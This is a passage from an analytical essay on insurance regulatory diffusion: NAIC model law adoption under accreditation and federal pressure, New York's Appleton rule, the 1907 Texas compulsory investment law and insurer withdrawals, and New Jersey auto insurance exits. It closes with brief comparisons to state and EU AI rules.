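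Model laws in the solvency group spread fastest when states faced both accreditation requirements and the threat of federal preemption. In 2019 the NAIC amended its models on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, to carry out an agreement between the United States and the EU. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, federal law could override state rules that were inconsistent with the agreement. Federal officials had to finish deciding which rules to override by 1 September 2022, and the NAIC made the amendments an accreditation standard from the same date. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* explains that a "substantially similar" law might not be close enough to avoid preemption, and the NAIC advised states to copy the models almost exactly. By early January 2022, 46 jurisdictions had changed their statutes and 26 of them had also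 changed their regulations, according to *States Continue Adoption of Amended Credit for Reinsurance Models* by the law firm Mayer Brown.

### Health models

States have been slower to take up the NAIC's health insurance models. ThinkAdvisor reported this in 2016, and a recent example suggests it is still true. In late 2024 the NAIC amended its rules on minimum standards for accident and sickness policies, including short-term health plans. No jurisdiction had adopted the amendments by March 2026, and one had by July. States have been quicker to adopt newer amendments on licensing public adjusters, who help policyholders with their claims. Those amendments date from spring 2025, and four jurisdictions had adopted them by July 2026.

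The accreditation programme gives states little reason to adopt model laws on health coverage quickly. Its legal standards for health organisations cover only capital, and anyone proposing a new standard has to explain how it relates directly to solvency, so a model law on what a health plan must cover would not qualify.

The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because health insurance differs from reinsurance in other ways. Voters notice changes to their health plans, and legislators argue about them. Congress also regulates much of health insurance, so a state may wait to see what the federal rules will be. Mandatory models spread further than health models, but the health record alone isn't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the penalty.

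### Agents' licences and the threat of a federal body

Licensing of agents and brokers, whom regulators call producers, is a better test because the threat came suddenly, after persuasion had failed. An agent who sold in many states had to meet each state's requirements and get a licence there. According to *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB* (2017), by the Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers, a trade body, the search for uniform licensing went back to the NAIC's founding in 1871. The NAIC had approved two model acts, but states did not enact either one uniformly, and neither act required states to recognise one another's licences.

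Congress intervened with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 12 November 1999. According to 2002 testimony by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, a majority of states had to adopt uniform licensing laws or accept one another's licences (reciprocity) within three years. The NAIC (2023) puts the required number at 29 jurisdictions. If the states failed, a new National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB) would take over licensing from them.

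The NAIC then completed a Producer Licensing Model Act, and the state legislatures moved quickly. By June 2001, 19 months after the federal Act and 17 months before the deadline, 35 had passed laws meant to satisfy Congress and ten more had bills awaiting final consideration, according to Insurance Journal's *NARAB Requirement for Licensing Reciprocity Surpassed* (2001). In January 2002, an insurers' trade group told Insurance Journal (2002) that 36 states had enacted the model and that 11 had yet to act, including New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Later that year the NAIC certified 35 states as reciprocal (Insurance Journal, 2002), so the states kept control of licensing.

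They did so by meeting the easier of the two conditions, reciprocity, and the federal threat led them to do little more. A state can recognise an out-of-state agent's licence without changing its requirements for its own agents, so many local rules stayed in place. The brokers' council congratulated the states but said the reform was incomplete, according to PropertyCasualty360's *CIAB* (2002). In its *State Licensing Handbook*, the NAIC still urges every state to adopt the whole model act "without deviation", because uniformity is impossible until they all do.

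### Data security after the Treasury's warning

The Insurance Data Security Model Law grew out of a strict state's rule, New York's cybersecurity regulation, which took effect in August 2017. According to the National Law Review's *NAIC Adopts Insurance Data Security Model Law*, the model follows that regulation closely. The drafters noted that any company that complied with New York's regulation would also comply with the model. The NAIC approved the model that autumn, after hackers had stolen customer data from several insurers.

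At about the same time, in *A Financial System That Creates Economic Opportunities* (2017), the U.S. Department of the Treasury urged the states to adopt the model promptly. If this did not produce uniform rules within five years, the Treasury wanted Congress to set data security requirements for insurers but leave supervision and enforcement to the states, according to Business Insurance's *Treasury recommends revamping Federal Insurance Office* (2017).

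States were slow to adopt the NAIC's cybersecurity model law. Several commissioners had doubted during the drafting that they could win support for such a bill in their own states, according to PropertyCasualty360's *States not rushing to pass NAIC cybersecurity model* (2018), and it was unclear whether states needed a law for insurers alone when they could regulate the data of all businesses together. This is consistent with Alexander and her colleagues' finding that models do better when they differ from existing law. An early NAIC briefing lists only four adopters: Michigan, Mississippi, Ohio and South Carolina. By the end of May 2022 there were 21, according to *A Comprehensive Guide to the NAIC Model Law* by the software company RadarFirst.

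The Treasury's five years therefore ended in October 2022 with the model adopted in 21 states, fewer than half. Adoption then slowed from between four and five states a year to seven jurisdictions in about four years, bringing the total to 28 by July 2026. States do not need to adopt the model for accreditation, though in 2018 it was still possible that they would.

The Treasury had much less leverage over the states than Congress had in 1999. Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, NARAB would have taken over automatically if the states missed the deadline. The Treasury could only recommend a law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Third Treasury Report on Regulatory Relief* listed the proposal among four that needed action by Congress. The states also had less to lose, because NARAB would have taken a power away from the commissioners, while the Treasury's plan would have let them keep enforcing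 the rules, with Congress writing the text.

New York's rule spread to other states through the model law. Insurers licensed in New York already had to meet its requirements, so each additional state that adopted the model added little to their costs. Companies that sold nothing in New York had to do new work to comply.

### Pressure and persuasion compared

The table sets the records side by side, with the number of jurisdictions that had adopted each text.

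| Model or amendments | Pressure on the states | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company act, group capital (2020) | Required for accreditation from 2026 | 49 by March 2026 |
| Reinsurance (2019) | Accreditation and federal preemption from 2022 | 46 by January 2022 |
| Annuity sales (2020) | Possible federal rule on retirement advice | 45 by March 2024 |
| Producer licensing (after 1999) | Automatic federal takeover in 2002 | 35 by June 2001 |
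| Holding company act, receivership (2021) | None | 30 by July 2026 |
| Data security (2017) | Treasury recommendation to Congress | 28 by July 2026 |
| Pet insurance (2022) | None | 16 by July 2026 |
| Annuity disclosure (2021) | None | 5 by July 2026 |
| Accident and sickness policies (2024) | None | 1 by July 2026 |
| Mortgage guaranty insurance (2023) | None | 0 by July 2026 |

The order is roughly what one would expect if uniformity came from penalties and credible federal threats. The annuity sales standard is the most promising counterexample, because it is not an accreditation requirement. It governs how agents recommend annuities, which are contracts that typically provide retirement income. According to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Fills in the Annuity Suitability Passage Map* (2024), 45 states had adopted the 2020 update and three more were considering it. Only three states had adopted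 an earlier amendment to the same regulation by the end of 2016.

But the states had a federal rival here too. The Department of Labor had tried to impose a fiduciary rule requiring retirement advisers to put their clients' interests first. In the spring of 2022 the NAIC was preparing for the rule's return and campaigning for wider adoption of its own standard. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2022) covers both efforts under a single heading. No federal takeover would have followed automatically, so the case does not fit the NARAB pattern exactly. The rule gave regulators an argument to take to their legislatures, but that doesn't show they would have failed without it.

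Pressure is a weaker explanation for the receivership amendments, which 30 jurisdictions adopted even though accreditation did not require them. Many legislatures may have added them to the bill that made the compulsory group capital changes, since both amend the same statute and including the optional text would have taken little extra work. The pet insurance model had no compulsory bill to accompany it, yet 16 jurisdictions adopted it in four years, which shows that a good number of states can be persuaded to adopt a model when the subject is new and few have laws on it. The NAIC's bulletin on insurers' use of AI had been adopted in 25 jurisdictions by July 2026, but a regulator can issue a bulletin without asking the legislature.

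Penalties explain near-unanimity better than they explain adoption in general. Every text in the table that reached 45 jurisdictions had either a penalty or a federal rival, and the texts with neither reached between 0 and 30. This conclusion is tentative because the NAIC attaches accreditation to technical subjects such as reinsurance, which legislators seldom fight over, so those laws might have spread widely anyway. Comparing the two sets of amendments to the holding company act reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the two sets also deal with different matters.

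Federal pressure also affects which model laws the NAIC writes. When a draft federal bill called the SMART Act threatened state control in 2004, the NAIC approved a model law on market conduct, meaning how insurers treat their customers. Insurance Journal (2004) described the law as one of several efforts to prove to Congress that federal direction was unnecessary.

The states can also keep their rules uniform without passing a new law each time. The NAIC's model law on reserves, the money that life insurers set aside for future claims, refers insurers to a Valuation Manual, which the NAIC's members can amend by vote. In August 2026, 51 jurisdictions, representing 97.67 percent of the relevant premiums, voted for 14 amendments to the next year's edition. State legislatures did not have to approve the amendments because they had agreed to this process when they passed the model law, which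 the NAIC requires for accreditation.

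## New York's rule for insurers' conduct in other states

New York needs only its own legislature to spread its insurance rules, whereas the NAIC's model laws spread only if dozens of legislatures agree to them. An insurer from another state can keep a New York licence only if it substantially meets New York's requirements for its own insurers, and regulators have read this to cover the company's business in every state. Insurers call this the Appleton rule, after Henry D. Appleton, New York's deputy superintendent of insurance in the early 1900s, according to SuperMoney's *Appleton Rule*. The legislature wrote the rule into the insurance code in 1939, and it is now in section 1106.

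### The Armstrong investigation and the expense limit

Some of the strictest requirements that the rule applied in other states came out of a scandal. In January 1905 three New York companies, Mutual Life, the Equitable and New York Life, held $1.25 billion, nearly half the assets of the country's ninety main life insurers. Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, gave these figures in *Life Insurance* and warned that such concentrated wealth gave the companies control over business and politics. The extravagance of James Hazen Hyde of the Equitable also made the public suspicious, according to EBSCO's *Armstrong Committee Examines the Insurance Industry*. That autumn the New York legislature's Armstrong Committee, named after its chairman, William Armstrong, investigated the industry.

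*A New Look at the New York Expense Limitation Law* (Mayerson, 1956) describes how little New York supervised life insurers before 1906. The superintendent could examine a company but did not have to, and no law limited what it spent. In 1906 the legislature passed a broad set of laws, which Mayerson, an actuary, later helped the state's insurance department administer. Four of them governed what companies did with customers' premiums. These capped the new business a company could write, the surplus it could keep and its expenses, and required it to share out its surplus every year among holders of participating policies, which pay dividends.

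The expense limit took effect in January 1907 and applied to all the business, "wherever done", of any life insurer operating in New York. By 1956 a company could pay the agent who sold an ordinary life policy no more than 55 percent of the first year's premium. A second limit covered everything the company spent on selling, including branch offices and 60 percent of its advertising. Each company filed an annual schedule to show that it had complied.

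These limits also restrained growth across the country. Mayerson compared model companies that all paid the maximum commissions. One with level sales had 38 percent of its first-year premiums left for advertising, agency meetings and the like, while one whose sales grew by 8 percent a year had 13 percent. A company subject to the limits had to hold down its spending to expand quickly in California, even if California had no such law.

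New York's rule reached into other states because life insurers charged the same premiums and paid the same dividends nationwide, and could not divide many of their expenses by state. If a company overpaid its agents in Kansas, the money came out of the same surplus that paid dividends in Buffalo. Mayerson concluded that New York could protect its own policyholders only by limiting all of a company's expenses. He added that the law also influenced companies without a New York licence, because many of them took their commission rates from licensed companies. He was defending a law he had helped to run, and he gave no figures for this wider influence.

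### What section 1106 leaves to the superintendent

The New York State Senate's *Additional requirements for foreign or alien insurer's license* contains the rule. Under subsection (e), a "foreign" insurer, meaning one from another US state, cannot keep its licence if it "fails to comply substantially" with a requirement on similar New York insurers that the superintendent judges reasonably necessary to protect the people of New York. The subsection does not mention business in other states, but it affects that business because the company as a whole must comply, and some requirements, such as the expense limit, apply to all of a company's business.

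Under subsection (f), an insurer loses its licence if it does a kind of business outside New York that New York insurers may not do at home, unless the superintendent judges the business harmless to New Yorkers. The insurer therefore needs the superintendent's approval, whereas under subsection (e) the superintendent has to find that a requirement is necessary.

In 1956, New York companies that sold participating policies could keep a surplus of no more than 10 percent of their reserves and liabilities. The cap did not strictly apply to companies from elsewhere, but Mayerson thought they had to comply with it substantially. The statute did not specify how far above 10 percent an insurer from Massachusetts could go and still be in substantial compliance.

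A dispute over an out-of-state insurer's investments and lines of business went to New York's highest court. In 1955 Connecticut General, a life insurer that had been licensed in New York for nearly a century, planned to buy at least 80 percent of the National Fire Insurance Company of Hartford. Connecticut's insurance commissioner held a hearing and approved the purchase. New York's superintendent said Connecticut General would lose its New York licence if it went ahead. New York barred its own life insurers from owning more than 2 percent of another company's stock, and out-of-state insurers had to comply with its investment limits "in substance". The superintendent also argued that a life insurer that controlled a fire insurer would be in the fire insurance business, which New York did not allow. Connecticut General's shareholders never voted on the plan, so New York had stopped a deal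 between two Connecticut companies that Connecticut had approved.

In 1958 the legislature settled what "in substance" meant for investments. It told the superintendent to disregard any investment that New York prohibited and check whether the insurer's remaining assets were enough. An out-of-state insurer could then own assets that a New York insurer could not, as long as it also held enough approved assets. The superintendent kept objecting to the purchase as a forbidden line of business, and Connecticut General sued.

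Connecticut General won by four votes to three in *Connecticut General Life Insurance v. Superintendent of Insurance*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1961. Judge Foster, writing for the majority, relied on the general rule that a subsidiary's business is not its parent's. He noted that the code mentions subsidiaries in many places but not in the sections on lines of business. Two other Connecticut life insurers, Aetna and Travelers, had owned fire and casualty companies since 1906 and 1907 without losing their licences. In 1939 the department had known of at least 49 such groups, containing 231 insurers. Chief Judge Desmond, dissenting, wrote that if the ban only stopped a life insurer from issuing fire policies in its own name, it did nothing to protect life policyholders. He cited the Armstrong Committee's warning that a life insurer that gained control of other businesses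 would end up managing them.

### Complying everywhere or forming a New York company

The dissent counted 70 life insurers doing business in New York. Those covered by the expense limit had adopted a single nationwide spending standard, and they worked hard to change it. After the legislature asked the industry to study the law in 1948, more than 25 actuaries worked on the first committee alone. Mayerson wrote that practically every company doing business in the state had lent its actuary to one of the committees. The legislature raised the limits in 1948 to allow for inflation and overhauled them in 1953 and 1954.

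Other national insurers put their New York business in a separate company. Jackson National Life Insurance Company sells annuities in the rest of the country, while Jackson National Life Insurance Company of New York sells them in New York. Lincoln National has Lincoln Life & Annuity Company of New York, and RiverSource has RiverSource Life Insurance Co. of New York. The parent insurer has no New York licence, so section 1106 does not govern its business in other states. The subsidiary must follow New York's rules but does little or no business elsewhere.

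Conversely, an insurer licensed in New York can follow the state's expense limits itself and own a subsidiary that sells elsewhere without them. The current limits exempt, with some exceptions, a licensed insurer's subsidiaries that have no New York licence, according to the New York State Senate's *Life insurance and annuity business; limitations of expenses*.

Under the Appleton rule, an insurer can therefore still offer a separate version, but only through a separate company with its own capital, accounts and management. This requirement raises the cost called D in the payoff model and may keep small insurers out of the state.

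### What the rule costs New Yorkers

Evidence on what New Yorkers lose under the rule comes mostly from single cases. A 1984 New York court opinion published by Leagle describes an insurer chartered in Missouri that had licences in every state except New York and Hawaii. It was a reciprocal, a group of members who insure one another through a common manager, and it had applied for a New York licence several times since 1949. New York requires reciprocals from other states to meet "substantially the same requirements" as its own, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 6113*. New Yorkers had one fewer insurer to choose from, but the case does not show whether they paid more as a result.

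Axcess Surety's *It's Time to End the Antiquated Appleton Law* (updated in 2026) argues that the rule also keeps products from people in other states. In New York, only a specialised insurer may write financial guarantee insurance, which pays if a borrower or other party fails to meet a financial obligation. A general insurer with a New York licence therefore hesitates to sell such products anywhere. The article lists lease bonds and utility bonds among those affected, but gives no prices or sales figures. Axcess sells bonds of this kind, so it has an interest in repeal.

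Axcess calls the rule protectionist, and the charge has some merit. A New York insurer must follow its home state's limits wherever it sells. Without the Appleton rule, a competitor from a laxer state could pay higher commissions, win more business and still sell in New York. The rule removes that advantage, which suits New York's insurers as well as its regulator.

The regulator's defence is that New Yorkers depend on the whole company. Mayerson pointed out that life insurance customers can't judge the final cost of a participating policy in advance, because it depends on the company's performance over decades. Customers who later find the company extravagant may be too ill to get cover elsewhere, and would in any case have to pay the costs of a new sale. Mayerson also credited the expense limit with making it unnecessary for New York to regulate life insurance prices directly. The argument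 for keeping kinds of insurance separate was similar. According to *The Multiple-Line Principle*, a paper published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, the founders of New York's system apparently wanted insurers to specialise and regulators to be able to judge more accurately how much money each kind required.

New York's superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, made a related argument about reserves in 2013. State regulators had agreed on new rules for a type of life policy that stays in force as long as the customer pays a set premium. According to Insurance Journal, Lawsky wrote to the other regulators that only five of the sixteen major sellers had increased their reserves. He took this as a reason to doubt the wider plan to replace fixed formulas for reserves. Tuohy (2013), in *Powerful Regulator And Industry Spar Over Reserving Requirements*, reported that life insurers were irate at the prospect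 of setting aside more. Larger reserves make a company safer for all its policyholders, but they also tie up capital, and insurers may pass some of that cost on in their prices.

### How far the Constitution lets a state reach

Under *Paul v. Virginia*, a state could exclude an outside insurer and so could set conditions for its entry. In *Osborn v. Ozlin* (1940), a challenge to a Virginia insurance law, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state's rule is not invalid merely because it has effects outside the state.

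The U.S. Supreme Court considered New York's rules for out-of-state insurers in *Hoopeston Canning Co. v. Cullen* (1943). The case involved reciprocals, groups whose members insure one another, that were managed from Illinois and insured canners and grocers against fire. New York required them to change how they ran their whole business. Members in every state had to use a standard contract, and an elected committee of members had to have final control. The groups also had to hold set reserves and admit no new member with net assets of $10,000 or less. The reciprocals argued that they did no business in New York because they signed their contracts in Illinois.

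Justice Black rejected this because the insured buildings stood in New York and the groups' engineers went there to inspect them. He reasoned that any rule on an insurer's solvency will affect what the company does in other states, and that New York need not give up its standards because an insurer is headquartered elsewhere. The reciprocals said their members saved 25 to 50 percent on the cost of ordinary insurance, and New York's lawyers did not dispute it. Black answered that this was an argument to make to the legislature.

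*Hoopeston* concerned due process and equal protection. A year later, in *South-Eastern Underwriters*, the Court held that insurance was interstate commerce. This exposed state insurance rules to another kind of challenge, because courts had long held that states may not obstruct interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act protected state insurance rules from most such challenges, but its protection may be weaker when a state regulates conduct elsewhere. In *FTC v. Travelers Health Association* (1960), the Supreme Court held that Nebraska's law could not shield a Nebraska insurer from federal action over advertising it mailed to other states.

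Outside insurance, the Court struck down laws that controlled prices in other states. New York had required distillers to charge its wholesalers no more than the lowest price they charged anywhere else that month. A distiller that had filed its New York price could not then cut its price in another state. The Court held the law invalid in *Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986) and struck down a Connecticut law on beer prices in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Axcess relies on both cases to argue that the Appleton rule is unconstitutional.

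The argument is weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which the Axcess article does not mention. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the price cases concerned laws that protected local interests from outside competition. The justices divided over whether the burden on producers could still make the law invalid, but a majority dismissed that claim too.

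*Ross* does not settle the Appleton rule's legal status. California's law applied to meat sold in California, while New York's rule reaches policies that an Ohio company sells to people in Ohio. The Court left room to object to a state directly regulating transactions wholly outside its borders between people with no connection to it. An insurer that has chosen to hold a New York licence has a connection, which probably helps New York. The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect a state's general AI law, so that law's defenders depend more on *Ross* than New York's insurance regulator does.

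### Rules on the product and rules on the company

An insurer can comply with a New York rule on policy wording by writing a separate version of the policy for that state. If a rule limits the company's total spending, the insurer must comply everywhere, form a separate company for New York, or stay out of the state.

Several AI duties resemble the spending limit. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks. The safety frameworks and disclosure statements under New York's RAISE Act also concern the company as a whole. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and that summary is the same for every country where they offer the model.

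A separate New York company would help an AI developer much less than it would a life insurer. Lincoln can give its New York company its own capital and leave its other business unchanged. But a New York subsidiary that offered its parent's AI model would not escape a rule on training or testing, because the parent would have trained and tested the model.

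## Texas in 1907, when twenty-one life insurers left

New York could limit a life insurer's spending in every state because few large companies would give up their New York customers. A year after New York passed those limits, Texas imposed a narrower requirement, and twenty-one life insurers stopped selling there. They included the Equitable, Mutual Life and New York Life, the three companies whose size had worried Louis Brandeis.

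The fullest account of the episode comes from people who wanted to keep the Texas law. In April 1912 a committee of the Texas Life Convention, speaking for insurers based in the state, sent a public commission a report made up largely of statements by Texas insurance commissioners. That July, Texas insurers, which had gained customers when the others left, reprinted it in an Atlanta newspaper as an advertisement, *Voters of Georgia, Read and Reread* (1912). Miller had no such stake, but *A Financial History of Texas* gives the withdrawal only a sentence, adding that people "hotly debated" the law's merits.

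### What Texas asked for

Governor Charles Culberson asked the legislature in 1897 to make life insurers invest part of their Texas premiums in the state. Legislators first tried a tax discount. According to Miller, a 1905 law taxed life insurers 2.25 percent of their Texas premiums, but only 0.5 percent if they invested a quarter of their entire assets in Texas. No national company could use the discount. A quarter of the assets of the three New York giants came to more than $300 million, over ten times what all life insurers had invested in Texas.

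The Robertson law, which took effect on 12 July 1907, required life insurers to invest at least 75 percent of the reserves behind Texans' policies in Texas securities or real estate. An insurer with $4 million in such reserves had to keep at least $3 million invested in the state, and could invest the rest of its funds as it liked.

Insurers also had to deposit securities in the state treasury or an approved Texas bank. This was the expensive requirement, because securities held in Texas were subject to local property tax. Legislators had heard objections to this cost while the bill was pending, and they let the insurance commissioner waive any requirement that would hurt policyholders.

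### Withdrawal, waiver and a partial retreat

The twenty-one companies, which had sold most of the state's life insurance for years, stopped writing new policies shortly before the law took effect. Thomas Love, who became commissioner that September, later said that most of them had blamed the tax on deposits for their exit without telling their policyholders about the waiver. The companies kept collecting premiums on policies they had already sold.

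More than 25 companies stayed. Those with small Texas reserves could make the deposit without paying much tax. Several large ones asked for a waiver, and the commissioner granted it whenever the deposit would have meant excessive taxation. The companies that had left said they still couldn't return, because a later commissioner might withdraw the waivers.

They had some reason to worry. According to the Texas Department of Insurance history, Love resigned as commissioner in January 1910, and three other people held the post over the next twelve months. But by then the waiver no longer mattered. Love had recommended in 1908 that the legislature repeal the deposit, and Robertson and Governor Thomas Campbell agreed.

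When repeal of the deposit looked certain, the Association of Life Insurance Presidents, which represented the companies that had left, met in New York and urged them all to demand together an end to compulsory investment as well. Federal antitrust law did not yet apply to insurers, so it did not prevent such a resolution.

In April 1909 the legislature repealed the deposit requirement by a large majority but kept the 75 percent rule. The new law, reprinted in *Voters of Georgia, Read and Reread*, made the rule easier to meet by counting loans to policyholders and an office building as Texas investments. A returning company could make up its shortfall at 10 percent a year. It also had to pay the premium tax for the years it had been away, although the state would forgive the penalties. The tax was at most 3 percent of premiums a year, so a company returning in 1912 would have owed less than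 a sixth of one year's premiums in back taxes.

Miller wrote that insurers obeying the 1907 law had paid 1 percent of premiums. From 1909, companies from outside Texas paid 3 percent, or 2 percent if they put enough of their reserves into Texas mortgages. If Miller is right, the change at least doubled the tax on outside insurers that had complied. The Texas companies called it a tax cut because they compared it with the old rate of 2.25 percent.

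Two of the twenty-one had returned by August 1909. They were probably Manhattan Life and Reliance Life, the only companies on both the list of departures and the list of insurers active at the end of 1911. Both were minor sellers in Texas, with $7.1 million and $1.6 million of insurance in force there. The other nineteen were still absent, and Metropolitan Life had also left because of the same law.

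### What happened to sales and investment

The Texas companies' report gave these figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New life insurance sold in Texas | $64 million (1906) | $48 million (1908) |
| Life insurers based in Texas | 5 (1907) | 19 (end of 1911) |
| Their assets | $1.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Their insurance in force | $18 million | $116 million |
| Life insurers' investments in Texas, leaving out companies that had withdrawn | $6.1 million (1907) | $24.9 million (January 1912) |

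New sales fell by only a quarter, although the departing companies had written more than half of the state's business. Their rivals sold less than $32 million in 1906. In 1908 those rivals and some new companies sold $48 million, at least 50 percent more, and so replaced a good part of the lost sales within eighteen months.

The fall in sales does not show how much the exit hurt Texans, because sales would have changed anyway. A banking panic in October 1907 led to a sharp recession. New York had also recently limited insurers' new business and selling expenses, so the New York companies might have sold less in Texas in 1908 even if they had stayed.

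A better estimate would compare Texas sales with those in similar states that had no such law. If sales in those states fell by 15 percent between 1906 and 1908, Texas sales would have been about $54 million without the exit, and the exit would account for $6 million of the $16 million fall. If sales in those states rose by 10 percent, Texas sales would have been about $70 million without the exit, and the exit would have reduced sales by $22 million. The Texas companies offered no such comparison.

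The growth of Texas insurers needs the same caution. In December 1912 George Ide, president of Home Life of New York, one of the companies that left, remarked on the "wonderful growth of new companies in all parts of the country", often started out of local loyalty (reprinted in Ide 1914, *Addresses and Papers*). Some of the fourteen additional Texas companies would probably have started without the Robertson law. But it is hard to attribute the more than sixfold rise in Texas companies' insurance in force, just after the biggest sellers had left, to a national trend alone.

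Commissioner Love said that nobody had complained of being unable to buy the life insurance they wanted. But Texas companies may have served better-off customers and left people who wanted small policies with less choice. Outside companies had insured 169,475 Texans at the end of 1906, for about $1,550 each, while Texas companies covered about 35,000 policyholders at the end of 1911, for about $3,300 each. The companies reported that premium rates had barely changed. They believed interest rates on loans had fallen, but gave no figures.

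Their investment figures are the weakest. The 1907 total leaves out the twenty-one departing companies' investments in Texas, which were $0.9 million in loans and $14.0 million in bonds, mostly railway bonds. Including these raises it to $21.0 million. Life insurers' investment in Texas had then grown by about $4 million if the departing companies had sold everything by 1912, or by about $19 million if they had kept it all. The last page of the advertisement, in the Atlanta Georgian (1912), put the increase at more than $25 million, which is larger than the whole total for January 1912.

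Insurers also had reasons other than the law to invest in Texas. Union Central of Cincinnati had $6.1 million in Texas mortgages and $8.9 million of insurance in force there. Reserves are normally only a fraction of insurance in force, so the company had probably invested far more than the law required. *Voters of Georgia, Read and Reread* estimated that John Hancock of Boston, which had never sold insurance in Texas, had about $5 million invested there.

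### Why most of the companies stayed away

After the legislature repealed the deposit requirement, the remaining investment rule looks cheap to obey. The companies that had left said that without the law they would have invested more in Texas than it required. According to Love, they repeatedly suggested replacing the rule with a heavy tax on insurers that did not invest in the state. In February 1912 the president of New York Life wrote to the commissioner that his company might do voluntarily what it had refused to do under compulsion.

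Love thought the objection "largely sentimental and psychological". Ide, who did not mention Texas by name, gave a more serious version of it. He argued that an insurer's trustees are responsible to policyholders for choosing safe investments, so if a state makes the choice and the investments turn out badly, policyholders have nobody to hold to account. He also objected to dividing a company's funds into separate pools for different places. He wanted the law to require full publicity, punish trustees personally for misconduct, and otherwise leave them free.

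But Home Life obeyed an investment order that Ide disliked at least as much. New York's 1906 laws told life insurers to sell all their company shares by the end of 1911. In April 1911, Ide asked legislators to repeal the requirement, calling it "a most appalling exercise of State power." By then his company had sold 4,678 shares and still held 8,662. Home Life could hardly leave New York, where it was chartered and had its head office, but it could do without the Texas market.

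New York's cap on new business may have made Texas even easier to give up. A company already selling as much as New York allowed lost little by leaving, since it could sell the same amount in other states. No figures show how many of the New York companies were at the cap.

The insurers also had reason to worry that other states would copy the Texas rule. One state's rule affected only a small part of a national company's funds, but if every state adopted it, three-quarters of a company's reserves would have to be invested where its customers lived, whatever the quality of the investments there. This could explain why companies refused a requirement that they described as harmless in practice. The association's resolution and Ide's speech both fit that explanation, but neither states that companies left Texas to discourage other states from copying the rule. Higher taxes and a sincere objection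 to compulsion are also plausible reasons for leaving.

The companies that stayed away did not get the rest of the law repealed. By 1912 Texas had nineteen insurers of its own, which had good reason to defend the law, and their association reported to the commission. The *Dallas Morning News* reported that even the Texas insurers admitted the deposit requirement had justified leaving, but the paper thought the companies that left no longer had that excuse. Governor Oscar Colquitt told a convention of life insurance men that trying to repeal the law during his term would be useless. Their departure had removed the law's strongest opponents from the Texas market and enlarged the group that benefited from it.

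The companies could still put pressure on the state as investors. In December 1911 the *Houston Chronicle* reported Texas bankers' claims that some big New York insurers had stopped buying Texas municipal bonds as punishment. The paper was unsure whether this was true, and its editors said they didn't care if the companies never came back.

### Other states and the end of the law

Several states took an interest in the law. The Texas commissioner, B. L. Gill, wrote to his counterpart in Mississippi that the results had been good. The Texas insurers addressed their advertisement to Georgia's voters, which suggests that they expected a similar proposal there. In May 1912, the insurers who opposed the law published *A Trial Test of Compulsory Investment Legislation*, a study of its economic results, so both sides treated Texas as a test case.

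Kansas considered a similar bill while Arthur Capper was governor, between 1915 and 1919. Charles Kirshner, of Kansas City, Missouri, wrote to Capper that it would be unfair to Kansas. Insurers had sold more policies in other states, he argued, so rules of this kind would send more of their money there and less to Kansas. By this argument, Texas could gain from being the only state with such a rule, but if every state had one, each would get only the investment that its own policies supported.

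Ide said in 1912 that "certain localities" had enacted compulsory investment laws, without naming them. Mississippi, Georgia and Kansas evidently discussed the idea, but there is no good evidence that any of them adopted it.

It is less clear how long the law lasted. Insurers were still writing to the governor about its effects after James Ferguson took office in January 1915, so it lasted more than seven years after the first insurers left. An article headed "Texas Securities", the term at the centre of the 1909 law, stayed in the state's insurance code until 1 January 1985, according to West Publishing's *Supplement to Texas Insurance Code* (1984). But the legislature may have dropped the 75 percent rule much earlier and kept the definition only for setting tax rates, which Texas had also based on insurers' investments in the state.

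## Insurers leaving under price and coverage rules, from the 1980s to 2026

The Texas law of 1907 governed where life insurers invested, but most of the state rules that have driven insurers away since the 1970s limited their prices or made them accept customers they would have turned down. An insurer can follow such rules in one state only, so it has no reason to adopt them nationwide. The rules mainly reduce V, the profit a company can make in the strict market, and a separate policy for that state won't restore it.

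### Car insurance in New Jersey

New Jersey requires car insurers to get approval before they change their prices. In the late 1960s claims grew more expensive, prices did not keep up, and insurers turned more drivers away. These drivers went into an assigned risk pool, which divided them among the companies. The pool covered over 400,000 drivers in 1972 and more than a million vehicles by 1978, according to *A Roadmap to Market Stability* (Worrall, 2002). Nine insurers left between 1976 and 1983, including Geico, Nationwide, Progressive and Safeco. Worrall, a Rutgers University economist, was arguing for an end to the price controls.

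In 1983 the state replaced the pool with a Joint Underwriting Association. Under the old pool, each company paid the claims of the drivers assigned to it, so it had a reason to fight fraud. The association divided all losses among all insurers, which removed most of that reason. Regulators also blocked a charge meant to let the association break even. By 1988 it covered half of the state's drivers. It ran up a deficit of more than $3 billion. The state made insurers absorb half of the deficit and charged drivers up to $222 each towards the rest.

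Car insurance was a leading issue in New Jersey's 1989 election for governor, and the winner, Jim Florio, brought in a law in 1990 that required insurers to accept any driver with nine or fewer penalty points. A company that stopped selling car insurance also had to surrender its licences for every other kind of insurance in the state. Fourteen more insurers had left by 1994. In 1998 the legislature ordered a 15 percent price cut, which insurers were to offset with savings from measures such as limits on medical fees. More than three years later the state had put only some of those limits in place.

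State Farm, New Jersey's largest car insurer, with more than 800,000 customers, announced in June 2001 that it would leave the state. AIG, with 213,000, followed soon afterwards, as did a smaller company with 90,000. Worrall estimated that one driver in five would soon need a new insurer. New Jersey had 67 companies selling car insurance, while Illinois, which did not regulate prices, had 129. The comparison exaggerates the effect of regulation, because New Jersey was also an expensive place to insure cars. It had the most vehicles per square mile of any state, and its injury claims cost about twice the national average per car.

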